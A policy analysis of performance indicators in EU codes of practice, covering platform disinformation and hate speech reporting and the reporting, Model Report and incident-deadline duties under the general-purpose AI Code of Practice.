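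Very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, report every six months, and other signatories report once a year. Smaller signatories may also replace the code's measures with ones that suit their service, or submit a plan for reaching full implementation over time. Those that do so choose which indicators to report and are due to receive a simplified template. They must confirm each year that the adaptations are still appropriate. A task-force of signatories, regulators, researchers and the Commission reviews the adaptations, but it decides by consensus, which presumably makes it hard to tell a member that it has chosen too little.

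### One indicator, from the text to the filed figure

Measure 2.1 commits companies to enforce policies against harmful disinformation in ads. Under its indicator, SLI 2.1.1, companies are to report figures on the actions they took to enforce each policy, such as removing or blocking ads, by member state or language.

Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) covers Facebook in the second half of 2025. Under SLI 2.1.1, it lists for each of thirty countries how many ads Meta removed from Facebook and Instagram for any reason, and how many it removed under its policies on health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour, and interference with voting or censuses. The totals are over 11 million and over 250,000 respectively. The code calls for a separate figure for each policy, but Meta combines several policies into one figure.

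Meta's count of removals under its misinformation policies should be smaller than its count of all removals, which includes them. But for Germany, Meta reports over 23,000 removals under the misinformation policies and over 21,000 in all, and for Estonia over 2,700 and over 700. The table also shows nearly five times as many removed ads in Malta as in Germany. The country figures add up to the totals, so perhaps somebody matched one column to the wrong countries. Meta updated this part of its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report in June 2026, but the figures for Germany and Estonia did not change.

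The summary at the front of the updated version gives a third number, over 6 million ads removed for violating Meta's misinformation policy, which is 24 times the total in the table. The two figures may rest on different definitions, but they imply very different trends. Meta reported over 170,000 such removals for the first half of 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and over 87,000 for the second half, according to Meta's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report. Between the second half of 2024 and a year later, the number roughly tripled if the table's total is used, or grew about seventyfold if the summary's figure is used.

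Even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret, because removals could triple if more misleading ads reached the platform or if Meta caught a larger share of them. The indicator leaves out the ads Meta missed, which Meta could not easily count.

Meta left another indicator, SLI 18.2.1, blank for all thirty countries. It was supposed to report how many items it removed from Facebook under the same misinformation policies, but it cited "technical limitations in attribution and aggregation". Yet Meta gives the number, over 3.4 million, later in the same report under the indicator for appeals (SLI 24.1.1).

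The appeals indicator is one of the more informative ones because it counts mistakes. Users appealed just over 3,000 of the removals, and Meta restored 2,081 items, about two thirds of them. But users appealed fewer than one removal in a thousand, probably when they had a good case, so the error rate for the other removals is likely to be lower.

### What the evaluations found

Mündges and Park studied the first full set of reports, 859 pages that five companies published in early 2023. Two people independently coded each section, and the lead authors settled any differences. For each measure, they recorded whether written answers or numbers were missing or inadequate and gave a score of 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good).

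| Company | Average score | Measures with gaps in numbers | Measures with gaps in written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.1 | 53% | 44% |
| TikTok | 2.0 | 50% | 43% |
| Meta | 2.0 | 65% | 52% |
| Microsoft | 1.9 | 59% | 54% |
| Twitter | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| All five | 1.9 | 64% | 55% |

The gaps were largest in the section on manipulation, where outsiders had most need of the numbers. This section covers things like fake accounts and paid-for followers, and 94 per cent of its measures with indicators lacked adequate data. The template lists twelve manipulation techniques, but Microsoft reported on only four. For three of those four, it counted only accounts it had already classed as fake, and it counted each account once, even if the account followed many pages. The political advertising section had no gaps in the numbers, but three of the five companies had opted out of most of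 it, saying they banned such ads.

Some figures also contradicted each other. TikTok reported that fake accounts made up 0.0067 per cent of its monthly active users, which Mündges and Park consider implausibly low, since Meta's estimate for its own platforms was around 5 per cent. EUbusiness, covering the same round of reports, says TikTok removed fake accounts equal to 0.6 per cent of its EU users, about ninety times as many. The companies may have counted different things.

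Mündges and Park graded the first set of reports for completeness, not accuracy. The next large evaluation, Botan and Meyer's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), covered the reports for the first half of 2024. It assessed seven services run by four companies against eight commitments, with two reviewers for each service. Of the 32 ratings, four were high, sixteen partial and twelve low. All eight of Microsoft's were low, although Botan and Meyer say its services carry a different kind of risk. They found that many claims lacked verifiable data and that no company provided full transparency or independent verification.

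Botan and Meyer also surveyed 91 media literacy experts, fact-checkers and researchers from 25 countries, whose answers did not match the ratings of the platforms' reports. TikTok's reports were rated best, with no low rating for any commitment, but respondents rated its support for researchers "poor" and its support for fact-checkers "very poor". Meta's reports had more gaps, but respondents rated its support for researchers "excellent". These are impressions from people in or close to one network, and the same study calls the platforms' efforts very limited overall. Still, they suggest that a complete report is weak evidence of a useful service. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026), a follow-up on fact-checking, again found the transparency commitments largely unfulfilled.

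Structural indicators might have shown whether any of this activity reduced disinformation, but they were hard to agree on. Signatories had promised a first set within nine months of signing. Mündges and Park report that the responsible working group had no workable proposal by then. The company TrustLab ran a pilot in three countries that measured what share of platforms' search results for known disinformation topics was false. Most people see posts in a feed that the platform selects for them, so a search-based measure misses much of what they see.

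The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback (2026) has since measured structural indicators from outside the platforms, in two waves using the same method. On most platforms, it found no significant difference in follower growth between credible accounts and accounts that repeatedly share misleading content. On X, formerly Twitter, the low-credibility accounts were gaining followers about 3.5 times as fast as the credible ones. X no longer files reports under the code, so this figure could only come from outside measurement.

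### Leaving the code, one measure at a time

Twitter left the disinformation code in May 2023, a few months after filing a report with many empty sections. Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok stayed, but Democracy Reporting International found in *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* that all four cut back their commitments considerably as the code was about to gain legal force. The code allows this, because each company lists the measures it accepts in a subscription document and can later drop one if it explains why.

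A company that does not deliver an indicator can drop the measure it belongs to, and its next report will look more complete. In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta subscribed to Measure 1.1, on keeping advertising money away from disinformation, but wrote that it was "not able to deliver" the indicators. Its report on the second half of 2025 lists the measure as "N/A". TikTok also notes that it did not subscribe to the measure in January 2025.

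Dropping a measure also ends the data series, sometimes just after an unexplained change in the figures. Measure 21.1 covers labels on false posts. Meta labelled over 67 million items on Facebook in the EU in the second half of 2023, but only over 27 million a year later. Over the same period, the number of fact-checking articles behind the labels rose from over 140,000 to over 150,000. People may have posted fewer copies of debunked claims, or Meta's matching software may have found fewer of them. Meta no longer subscribes to Measure 21.1, so its latest report has no figure for this indicator.

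### Conversion under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks such as threats to elections. In February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, endorsed the disinformation code as a code of conduct under Article 45 of the DSA, with effect from 1 July 2025. According to the Transparency Centre, the website where signatories publish their reports, the text is unchanged apart from technical amendments and small edits to the preamble.

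The main change is that very large platforms now undergo an independent audit every year, as the European Commission explains in *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), a notice on the first reports since the conversion. The notice adds that the code is a benchmark for whether these platforms meet their duty to reduce risks. But the auditors work from benchmarks that the platform itself supplies, and according to the preamble, these are expected to differ between companies. Mündges told Tech Policy Press that this leaves platforms considerable "wiggle room". Because the indicators have no targets, an auditor has little else to measure against.

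Article 45(3) of the DSA closely resembles Article 56 of the AI Act, but its wording is firmer because it calls for codes to contain key performance indicators, while the AI Act adds the qualifier "as appropriate". However, Article 45(4) of the DSA still has regulators evaluate codes with regard to the indicators they "might" contain.

Both laws use nearly the same sentence on size, and neither defines size or capacity. The disinformation code fills the gap with its user threshold, two reporting frequencies and shorter template, which at least shows that drafters can turn the sentence into working rules.

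### The hate speech code

In May 2016 Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and YouTube signed a three-page hate speech code with twelve commitments. According to *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (2025), a study of the groups that did the monitoring, the main commitment was to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours and remove content that broke the rules. Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and others joined later.

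The European Commission attached a monitoring exercise to the code. For a few weeks, organisations in different EU countries searched for posts they considered illegal hate speech and reported them to the platforms. They followed a method agreed with the Commission and recorded how quickly each platform responded and whether it took the post down. The Commission then published the results.

| Results published | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
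|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |
| April 2026 | 58% | 61% |

The share of notices reviewed within a day more than doubled in just over a year. Publishing the scores probably helped, since each company could compare its own with its competitors'. But Germany passed a law in 2017 that threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million over illegal content, so the code may not account for the whole increase.

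The decline after 2020 is harder to explain. New companies joined, so the average covers a changing group of platforms. The organisations also chose which posts to report, and if they picked more borderline cases, the removal rate would fall without any change in the platforms' behaviour. A removal rate of 100 per cent was never the aim, because the companies promised to remove a post only if they agreed it was hate speech.

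The exercise also took place at a particular time of year, and a company that suspects a test is under way can assign more staff to review notices. In 2020 the Commission noted that separate, comparable evaluations at other times had given different results, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal #HateSpeech online* (2020). The Commission told the platforms to assess notices consistently over time.

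In January 2025 a revised hate speech code replaced the old one and became a code of conduct under the DSA, as the disinformation code did a month later. According to Lacourt, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, the companies now allow a network of "Monitoring Reporters", public or non-profit bodies with expertise in hate speech, to do the checking. The companies also promised to make their best efforts to review at least two thirds of these reporters' notices within 24 hours, which gives the indicator an explicit target.

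In the first round under the new code, 41 reporters from 24 countries sent 3,356 notices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). Together, the platforms reviewed 57.7 per cent of the notices within 24 hours, well short of two thirds, and removed 60.6 per cent of the reported content. Electron Libre calls this removal rate a slight decline from about 64 per cent in 2022, but the European Commission cautions that the method has changed significantly since then. Comparing platforms within the same round is more reliable. *ME 2026*, a report by INACH, the network that coordinated the monitoring, found relatively high removal rates at TikTok and Facebook and much lower ones at YouTube and Instagram.

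### Who should do the counting

Under the hate speech code, a few organisations with modest resources produced two easily understood numbers. Because they sent the notices themselves, they knew how many they had sent, when they had sent them and whether each post was still online, so no company could change the result by redefining a category or leaving a field blank. Under the disinformation code, the platforms supplied hundreds of pages, and researchers spent much of their effort working out what was missing.

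The outside method covers much less, however. It tests how a platform handles reported posts and leaves out hate speech that nobody noticed. Only the platforms know how many ads they reject before publication or how many accounts they close. A code has to rely on the companies for such figures, and the best it can do is define each one tightly, prevent companies from dropping it later and give an auditor access to the underlying records.

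The closest equivalent for AI would be a set of test requests. Testers could ask publicly available models for help that the models should refuse, such as instructions for an attack, and count how often they got it. They would not need access to the company's internal systems, but they would need experts to judge whether an answer would help an attacker, and they could not publish the requests that worked. Much of what AI developers promise takes place inside the company, often before a model is released, so test requests could not show whether a developer has encrypted its model weights or whether its board has read a risk assessment.

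AI safety indicators also cover far fewer cases. Content moderation involves millions of similar decisions, so percentages are meaningful and trends show up quickly. If the 3,356 notices were a random sample, the 24-hour figure would have a margin of error of less than two percentage points, compared with more than twenty points for a sample of twenty. If a developer releases four models in a year and publishes one report late, its punctuality rate is 75 per cent, and a rate of 100 per cent the next year would not be evidence of a trend.

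An average also hides the failures that matter most for AI. A platform that removes 61 per cent of reported hate speech has spared people some of it, but a developer achieves very little by protecting the same share of the copies of its model weights, because a thief needs only one copy.

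## Why the EU code dropped its indicators

The first two drafts of the AI code named the disinformation code as an influence and, like that code, made indicators part of their structure. The third draft contained no indicators and no longer listed the disinformation code as an influence. The drafters removed the indicators deliberately and said so, but they may have dropped the disinformation code from the list by accident during editing.

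### Four versions in eight months

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which independent experts wrote within weeks of starting work, had three levels: measures, sub-measures and indicators. The indicators would show that a developer had complied with a sub-measure. The drafters suggested attaching several to each sub-measure that dealt with a severe risk. They had not yet written most of these indicators, and they told readers that any gaps were due to the tight schedule and were not final decisions.

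The second draft followed on 19 December 2024 with 65 indicators, and stakeholders could comment until 15 January 2025. The drafters wrote that the draft still lacked the detail they expected in the final Code, "especially for the KPIs". At that point they planned to make the indicators more precise and perhaps add more.

Less than twelve weeks later, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reversed the plan. It said in two sentences that the drafters had left out the indicators and "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments", and that stakeholders "should not expect" any indicators in the final version.

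| Version | Date | Top level of the text | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | 22 measures | Planned, with gaps put down to lack of time |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 21 commitments | 65, described as preliminary |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 18 commitments | None, and none to expect |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | 12 commitments | None |

The drafting plan at the front of the third draft gives no reason for dropping the indicators. The accompanying announcement, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), mentions a more streamlined structure and the chairs' wish to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as technology evolves. Both aims fit with dropping the indicators, though the announcement does not mention the indicators.

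Time pressure was probably a factor too. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. The drafters had 336 submissions on the second draft to work through, and several commitments still had no indicators. Agreeing on indicators that a dozen competing companies would accept could have taken months. Even without indicators, the Code came out ten weeks late.

The first two drafts stated that indicators for providers of models with systemic risk would reflect differences in size and capacity, as Article 56(5) requires. The third draft dropped this commitment along with the indicators, but kept a general principle that measures should take account of a provider's size. That left the reports as the only part of the Code to which the Act's rule on size could apply.

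Copyright holders lost the most when the code dropped its indicators, because the sharper reporting commitments deal with systemic risk and did not replace the copyright indicators. The third draft commits companies to draw up, update and implement a copyright policy, but does not mention a report to the AI Office. The final chapter on copyright has five measures, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. An author who wants to know whether a company respects an opt-out from AI training therefore has no figures, only the company's policy if it is published. The author would not have learned much more from the indicators, but they called for documents that the AI Office could have requested and counted.

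### The Commission's opinion and the Board's assessment

On 1 August 2025, three weeks after the Code came out, the Commission adopted its opinion, C(2025) 5361, that the Code adequately covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. CADE reports that the Commission accepted the lack of indicators only for the time being. BABL AI's *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (2025) adds that the Commission encouraged exploring performance metrics and expanding reporting in later versions.

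The AI Board assessed the Code separately, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the European Commission records that the Board also confirmed it as adequate. Anyone who thinks Article 56 requires indicators therefore disagrees with both bodies that the Act put in charge of the question.

The two findings are weaker evidence on whether indicators would be a good idea, because the Commission had a strong practical reason to accept the Code as drafted. The duties for providers of new models began to apply on 2 August 2025, one day after the opinion. If the Commission had rejected the Code for lack of indicators, companies would have had no recognised way to show compliance when the duties began. The encouragement to explore metrics later also suggests that the Commission objected less to indicators as such than to introducing them in 2025.

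### The objections to indicators

Industry criticized how detailed the drafts were overall, and the indicators were the most detailed part. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper on the second draft from the German Bundestag's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" that would hamper innovation and growth in Europe. *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews, 2025) also reported companies' complaints about the burden.

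The burden would have varied a lot between indicators. Reporting the share of engineering hours spent on elicitation would require timesheets that sort every hour by purpose, which few software companies keep. Reporting how many days after release a company published a Model Report would require only two dates. Written reports also take time, and explaining in prose how it re-tested its models may take a company longer than filling in a percentage. Burden is therefore a good reason to drop the indicators based on hours, but hardly a reason to drop all 65.

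A more serious objection is that indicators can add duties the Act does not contain. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025), a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes the official description of the final Code as help with existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but not to spend 10 per cent of their research hours on exploratory safety research, a target in the second draft.

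Not signing would only partly free a company from that target, because the Code is also a benchmark for non-signatories. A signatory that missed the target might face closer supervision or a larger fine for some other breach.

This objection is convincing for targets that the drafters invented, but it does not apply to an indicator that only measures whether a company did what it had already promised. If a company promises a Model Report for every model with systemic risk, measuring the share of those models that have one adds no new duty, and neither does setting a target of 100 per cent.

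Another reason was that the science is unsettled. The drafters wrote that finding the most effective ways to understand and ensure the safety of these models "remains an evolving challenge". A target of 75 per cent for evaluations with high validity means little if experts disagree about which evaluations are valid. Fixed numbers might also tie companies to the methods of 2025, while the drafters wanted them to compete to invent better ones.

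However, the drafters' solution to this problem requires measurement. They wanted the Code to recognise alternative approaches if a company can show "equal or superior safety outcomes" with less effort. A company cannot show this without an agreed way of comparing outcomes. If the Code has no such measure, the AI Office has to decide case by case, probably based on whatever evidence the company selects.

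The immaturity of the science is also a good reason not to put a number on how safe a model is, but it matters much less for counts of overdue reports or unprotected copies of model weights, which anybody with access to the records can make.

Indicators may also go out of date quickly, and the Code is slow to change because reviews can be two years apart and signatories have to sign each update. A benchmark on which every model gets full marks could therefore stay in the Code for a long time. To avoid this, the second draft suggested referring to sources that are updated separately from the Code, such as incident databases, technical standards and guidance from the AI Office.

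Letting the AI Office update the indicators after companies sign would keep them current, but it would also let the office change what those companies had agreed to. A company that promises to meet whatever target the office publishes next year gives up much of the control that makes a code voluntary. The easiest compromise is probably to fix the indicators that don't go out of date, such as deadlines, and leave benchmarks to guidance that companies don't sign.

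Critics also worry that indicators encourage box-ticking, with good reason given Goodhart's law. But removing the indicators does not prevent this, because companies can fill in a written report just as mechanically. The platforms' first reports under the disinformation code had gaps in the written answers almost as often as in the numbers.

A better argument against indicators is that the AI Office may have few companies to supervise. The drafters expected only a small number of models with systemic risk, and by the third draft, information from the AI Office seemed to confirm this. Regulators need summary figures most when they supervise thousands of companies and cannot read what each one sends. The AI Office can read every Model Report from perhaps a dozen companies, and it can learn more from a frank page about a failed test than from a percentage. This argument holds only as long as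 the AI Office has enough experts to read the reports closely and the companies are frank.

### What the Code gave up

The drafters themselves made the most detailed case for indicators. They wrote in the first draft that providers should understand as clearly as possible how to satisfy each sub-measure, with indicators as evidence. This clarity would help companies, because a developer told to evaluate its model "rigorously" cannot know when it has done enough, whereas a requirement to re-run all its top-tier evaluations every six months makes that clear. The drawback is that many companies will do no more than the indicator requires, so a developer that would have run twelve tests under a vague duty may run eight under a clear one.

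For regulators and the public, the main benefit of indicators is being able to compare companies. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, took part in drafting the code. Its comment, *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, argues that documentation is most useful when it is comparable across models. The comment welcomes the Model Documentation Form, a template that the drafters added in the third draft, and does not call for indicators, but its reasoning applies at least as well to safety tests. If one company reports that it "extensively" tested a model for help with cyberattacks and another that it did so "thoroughly", a reader can't tell which tested more.

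However, many of the second draft's indicators were defined so loosely that, like the platforms' reports on disinformation, they would have produced figures that looked comparable but weren't. That was a good reason to write better definitions, but drafters who were short of time might have preferred to drop the indicators.

Indicators can also give early warning. If a developer has eight evaluations for its highest risk tier and re-runs all eight in one half-year, seven in the next and six in the one after, the share re-run falls from 100 to 87.5 to 75 per cent, and the AI Office can ask why before anything has gone wrong. Three written reports might each describe only the tests that the developer ran, so an official would have to compare them to notice the missing ones. With only eight evaluations, the drop could simply mean that one specialist left, but a noisy figure is good enough to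 prompt a question, provided that nobody bases fines on it.

Supporters of indicators can also point to the Act. The words "as appropriate" in Article 56 let the AI Office leave indicators out, but they more easily justify omitting a whole category, such as measures of how safe a model is, than omitting every possible indicator from the Code's three chapters. The Commission's opinion accepted the Code as it stood, and CADE's account of the opinion mentions no finding on whether a few simple indicators would have been appropriate.

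On balance, the drafters had good reasons to drop most of the 65 indicators, but their reasons for dropping the simplest ones, deadlines and completeness counts, were weak. These need no new science, add few duties and stay valid when the models change. However, they are also the least informative about safety, so the Code lost less by dropping them than one might expect from the total of 65.

### Indicators by other routes

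The AI Office has other ways to get comparable information and has since used some of them, including templates. The Model Documentation Form lets a company record the required facts about a model in a single place, and the AI Office also prepared a template for the public summary of training content. Templates set the questions a company answers but not what counts as a good answer, so regulators can compare answers without setting a target. These two templates cover the model and its data, but not how well a company manages severe risks.

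The checklist for Measure 8.1 comes closer to that. On 28 October 2026, more than a year after companies began to sign the Code, the EU's Publications Office issued it as part of the legal study of Commitment 8. The European Commission explains there that Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for severe risks, most needs clarification. The study interprets the text and also draws on good practice in other safety-critical industries.

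The AI Office could easily turn such a checklist into an indicator by asking every signatory which items it had completed and calculating a percentage for each company, much as researchers did with the White House commitments. But the percentage would count trivial and vital items equally, so the checklist is probably more useful as a list of interview questions.

The checklist is not binding, but if the AI Office comes to treat it as the normal reading of Measure 8.1, a company that ignores it will have to explain why. Companies that feared indicators would add to their duties may find that guidance adds to them too, without a consultation on the wording of each item.

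Harmonised standards could have a much larger effect because only they give a presumption of conformity (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). Technical standards often specify test methods and pass marks, so a standard for general-purpose models could in effect contain indicators with targets, which companies would have a strong reason to meet.

Such a standard is some way off. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* gives August 2027 or later as the expected date for standards and describes the Code as a way to show compliance until then. Standards bodies face the same problem as the Code's drafters, because they cannot standardise a measurement that does not yet work. But they have more time, and their members include engineers from the companies that would have to run the tests.

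Drafters had a chance to return to indicators in the EU's next AI code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. It covers the marking of AI-made images, sound, video and text so that people and software can recognise them. Independent experts wrote this code too. The European Commission (2026) collected feedback on the second draft until 30 March, and the final version came out on 10 June 2026.

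*Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a guide to the final text by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes commitments, measures and sub-measures. The wording shows how firm each one is, since signatories "will" do some things, are "encouraged" to do others and "may" do the rest. The structure has no indicators but is otherwise close to the one planned in the first draft of the general-purpose code.

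This is surprising, because marking is much easier to measure than severe risk. Testers could compress and crop 10,000 marked images as a social network would, then count how many marks a detector still finds. They could run the same detector on 10,000 photographs to see how often it raises a false alarm. Both samples would be large, and outsiders could check the results without access to a company's internal records. If immature science had been the only obstacle to indicators, they should have reappeared here. The drafters may have worried about burden or about stretching the law, or expected marking techniques to change too quickly for a fixed pass rate.

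The marking code's stated purpose is also hard to measure with an indicator. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) quotes an objective that includes improving the internal market, promoting human-centric AI and supporting innovation. A count of surviving watermarks could not show whether a code had done all that, so drafters would first have to set a narrower goal, for example that people can tell a fake video from a real one.

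Again, the missing indicators did not prevent approval. The Commission and the AI Board both found the marking code adequate, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Morais Leitão (2026), a Portuguese law firm, dates the Commission's opinion to 8 July 2026 and the Board's assessment to the following day. Two codes under the AI Act have now passed both assessments with no sign of formal indicators in either, so a company that opposes indicators in the next round can cite settled practice.

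According to CADE, the review of the general-purpose code is due by the summer of 2027 but could come sooner if technological developments, emerging risks or enforcement experience call for changes. Enforcement experience may matter most, since the AI Office now reads companies' reports and has the power to fine them. If the reports are too different to compare, the office will have a concrete reason to ask for indicators and will know which ones were missing. The first standards might arrive at about the same time, and the AI Office could then decide to let them set the indicators.

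## What the EU code makes developers report, and who checks it

Without indicators, the AI Office has to judge a company largely by what the company writes to it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the safety and security chapter of the final Code, sets out what companies must send and fixes most of the deadlines in days or weeks. The word "indicators" remains in the measure on risk culture, which gives examples such as anonymous surveys that find staff comfortable raising concerns. But the measure sets no target for these surveys, and companies do not promise to send anyone the results.

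### From notification to Framework

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is training its first model above 10^25 floating-point operations. On Monday 4 January 2027 it calculates that the training run will pass this threshold, and it plans to release the model on 1 June. Ignoring public holidays, the Act and the Code set the following timetable.

| Report | Trigger | Latest date in the example | Reader |
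|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The company learns that the model has passed the threshold or will pass it | 18 January 2027, two weeks later | Commission |
| Safety and Security Framework | Notification and planned release | Internal approval by 15 February, access for the AI Office by 22 February | AI Office |
| Model Report | Release | 1 June, the day of release | AI Office |
| Updated Model Report | Six months since the last report, or an earlier change in the risk | 1 December 2027 | AI Office |
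| Framework assessment | Twelve months since release, or earlier doubts about the Framework | 1 June 2028 | The company itself |
| Published summaries | The public needs them for assessing or reducing systemic risk | None | The public |

Article 52 of the Act requires the notification, which contains the information showing that the model meets the threshold. The company must approve the Framework internally within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the release. In the example, the four-week deadline comes first. If the company instead released the model on 22 February, it would have to approve the Framework by 8 February.

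The Framework lists when the company will run lighter tests during development, for instance each time it has used a certain amount of additional computing power. It also defines risk tiers based on what a model can do and outlines the safeguards each tier would need. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. However, each company defines its own tiers, so they are hard to compare across companies.

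For each risk that has tiers, the Framework also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, such as a 50 per cent chance by March 2028. These estimates are among the few figures in the Code that later events can prove wrong. After a few years, the AI Office could see which companies tend to misjudge when their models will reach higher tiers, although companies could make their estimates hard to prove wrong by giving very wide ranges.

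A company can organise its Framework to suit its work, so an official may struggle to find where it covers a particular measure. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 maps the company's practice to the Code, which makes omissions easier to spot. But such a mapping is based on what the company believes satisfies the Code, so the AI Office still has to decide whether the practice is good enough and whether staff follow it.

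The yearly Framework assessment would be the best evidence on that last point. In it, the company examines whether its procedures still suit the risks, and lists and explains every time it has not followed the Framework since the last assessment. If a lapse might happen again, the company also writes a plan to prevent it. The final text does not penalise a company for finding problems, whereas a company met KPI 15.2 in the second draft only if the assessment was positive. But Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access only to the Framework and its updates and does not mention the assessment, so the AI Office would presumably have to request the list of lapses.

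### The Model Report

The Model Report describes how the company trained the model and expects people to use it, and which principles the model should follow. It includes the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The company also reports all evaluation results relevant to severe risks, its safeguards and their limitations, any available reports by outside evaluators, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. The company may redact only what national security law requires.

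Measure 7.2 is the most demanding part. The company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and how much safety margin it has left. It must also name the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this justification. For example, it might argue that its model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon because the model always fails at one laboratory step. It would then have to state that the argument fails if users can connect the model to specialised software that handles this step. If such software appears, the company and the AI Office will know that the report needs an update.

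A written case has to connect the evaluation results to the decision to release the model, so an expert can look for the weakest step in the argument and ask about it. No indicator can make that connection. A company that re-ran 100 per cent of its top-tier evaluations would report the same figure whether the model passed them comfortably or came close to a dangerous result in each.

Measure 7.3 also lets the AI Office check more than the scores. For each relevant evaluation, the company supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If a software fault cuts off the model's answer in 20 per cent of attempts, the score understates what the model can do, and the chance that at least one of five samples reveals the fault is about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8^5). If the fault affects only 5 per cent of attempts, the chance drops to about 23 per cent. The AI Office may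 ask for more samples, and sixty would raise that chance to about 95 per cent.

The report is much less useful for comparing companies. Under Measure 3.4, a company may express its estimate of a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. One company could call the risk of a major cyberattack "moderate", while another could estimate a 1 to 3 per cent chance of €50 million to €500 million in damage. Both would have met their commitment, but an official could not tell which model is more dangerous.

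Comparison over time is a little easier. Each update comes with a log of what changed and why, and the company reports how scores compare across versions of the model. But companies replace tests once they become too easy for models, and they may rewrite their tiers between one model and the next. The Code does not commit them to keeping any test or scale the same for several years, so results can stop being comparable whenever a company updates its methods.

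A company can also meet the deadline by sending the AI Office its report on the day of release, which leaves no time for anyone to object beforehand. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may delay the full report by up to 15 business days, until 22 June in the example. It must still promptly send an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model and any information on how the model changes the wider risk landscape. The evaluation results could therefore arrive three weeks after the public starts using the model.

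### Updates and published summaries

After release, the company updates the Model Report whenever it has reason to believe the report's justification has been seriously weakened. If the cause is a deliberate change, such as giving the model access to new tools, the company must finish the new assessment and the update before it releases the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time". The company gives the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it internally.

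The six-month rule applies only to a company's most capable models on the market. The company can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if it can show that the model is no riskier than another model that counts as safe. The company in the example would not have to send an update on 1 December if it planned to release a successor on 20 December. The Code does not specify what happens if the successor is late.

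The update requires a full risk assessment, but the company can reuse any parts that are "still appropriate", so it doesn't have to repeat pointless tests. The AI Office then receives an argument for why an old result still holds, instead of the count of new results that the second draft's indicators would have provided.

The public sees much less. Companies promise to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a company can decide that a summary is unnecessary. If it publishes one, it may remove details that would help attackers or reveal sensitive commercial information. A Model Report summary must include a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The final Code also drops the five-day publication deadline that was in KPI 21.2 of the second draft.

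### Serious incidents

The deadlines are tightest when a model is involved in real harm. Companies report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

| Report | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| First report | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
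| First report | Death of a person | 10 days |
| First report | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Intermediate report | The incident remains unresolved | At least every four weeks after the first report |
| Final report | The company has resolved the incident | Within 60 days |

The deadline for the first report runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that never notices has no deadline. Suppose a company discovers on 20 September 2027 that criminals used its model for a serious cyberattack three weeks earlier. It has to send the first report by 25 September and an update by 23 October. If it resolves the incident on 10 November, the final report is due by 9 January 2028.

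The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and the company's response. A root cause analysis can follow. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. Companies may worry that a report will be used against them, so the Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's data protection law, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold.

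The Code's list of incidents includes cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), does not mention. That definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and infringements of fundamental rights law. A company could therefore argue that it had no legal duty to report a breach that did little damage, even though it promised in the Code to report it within five days.

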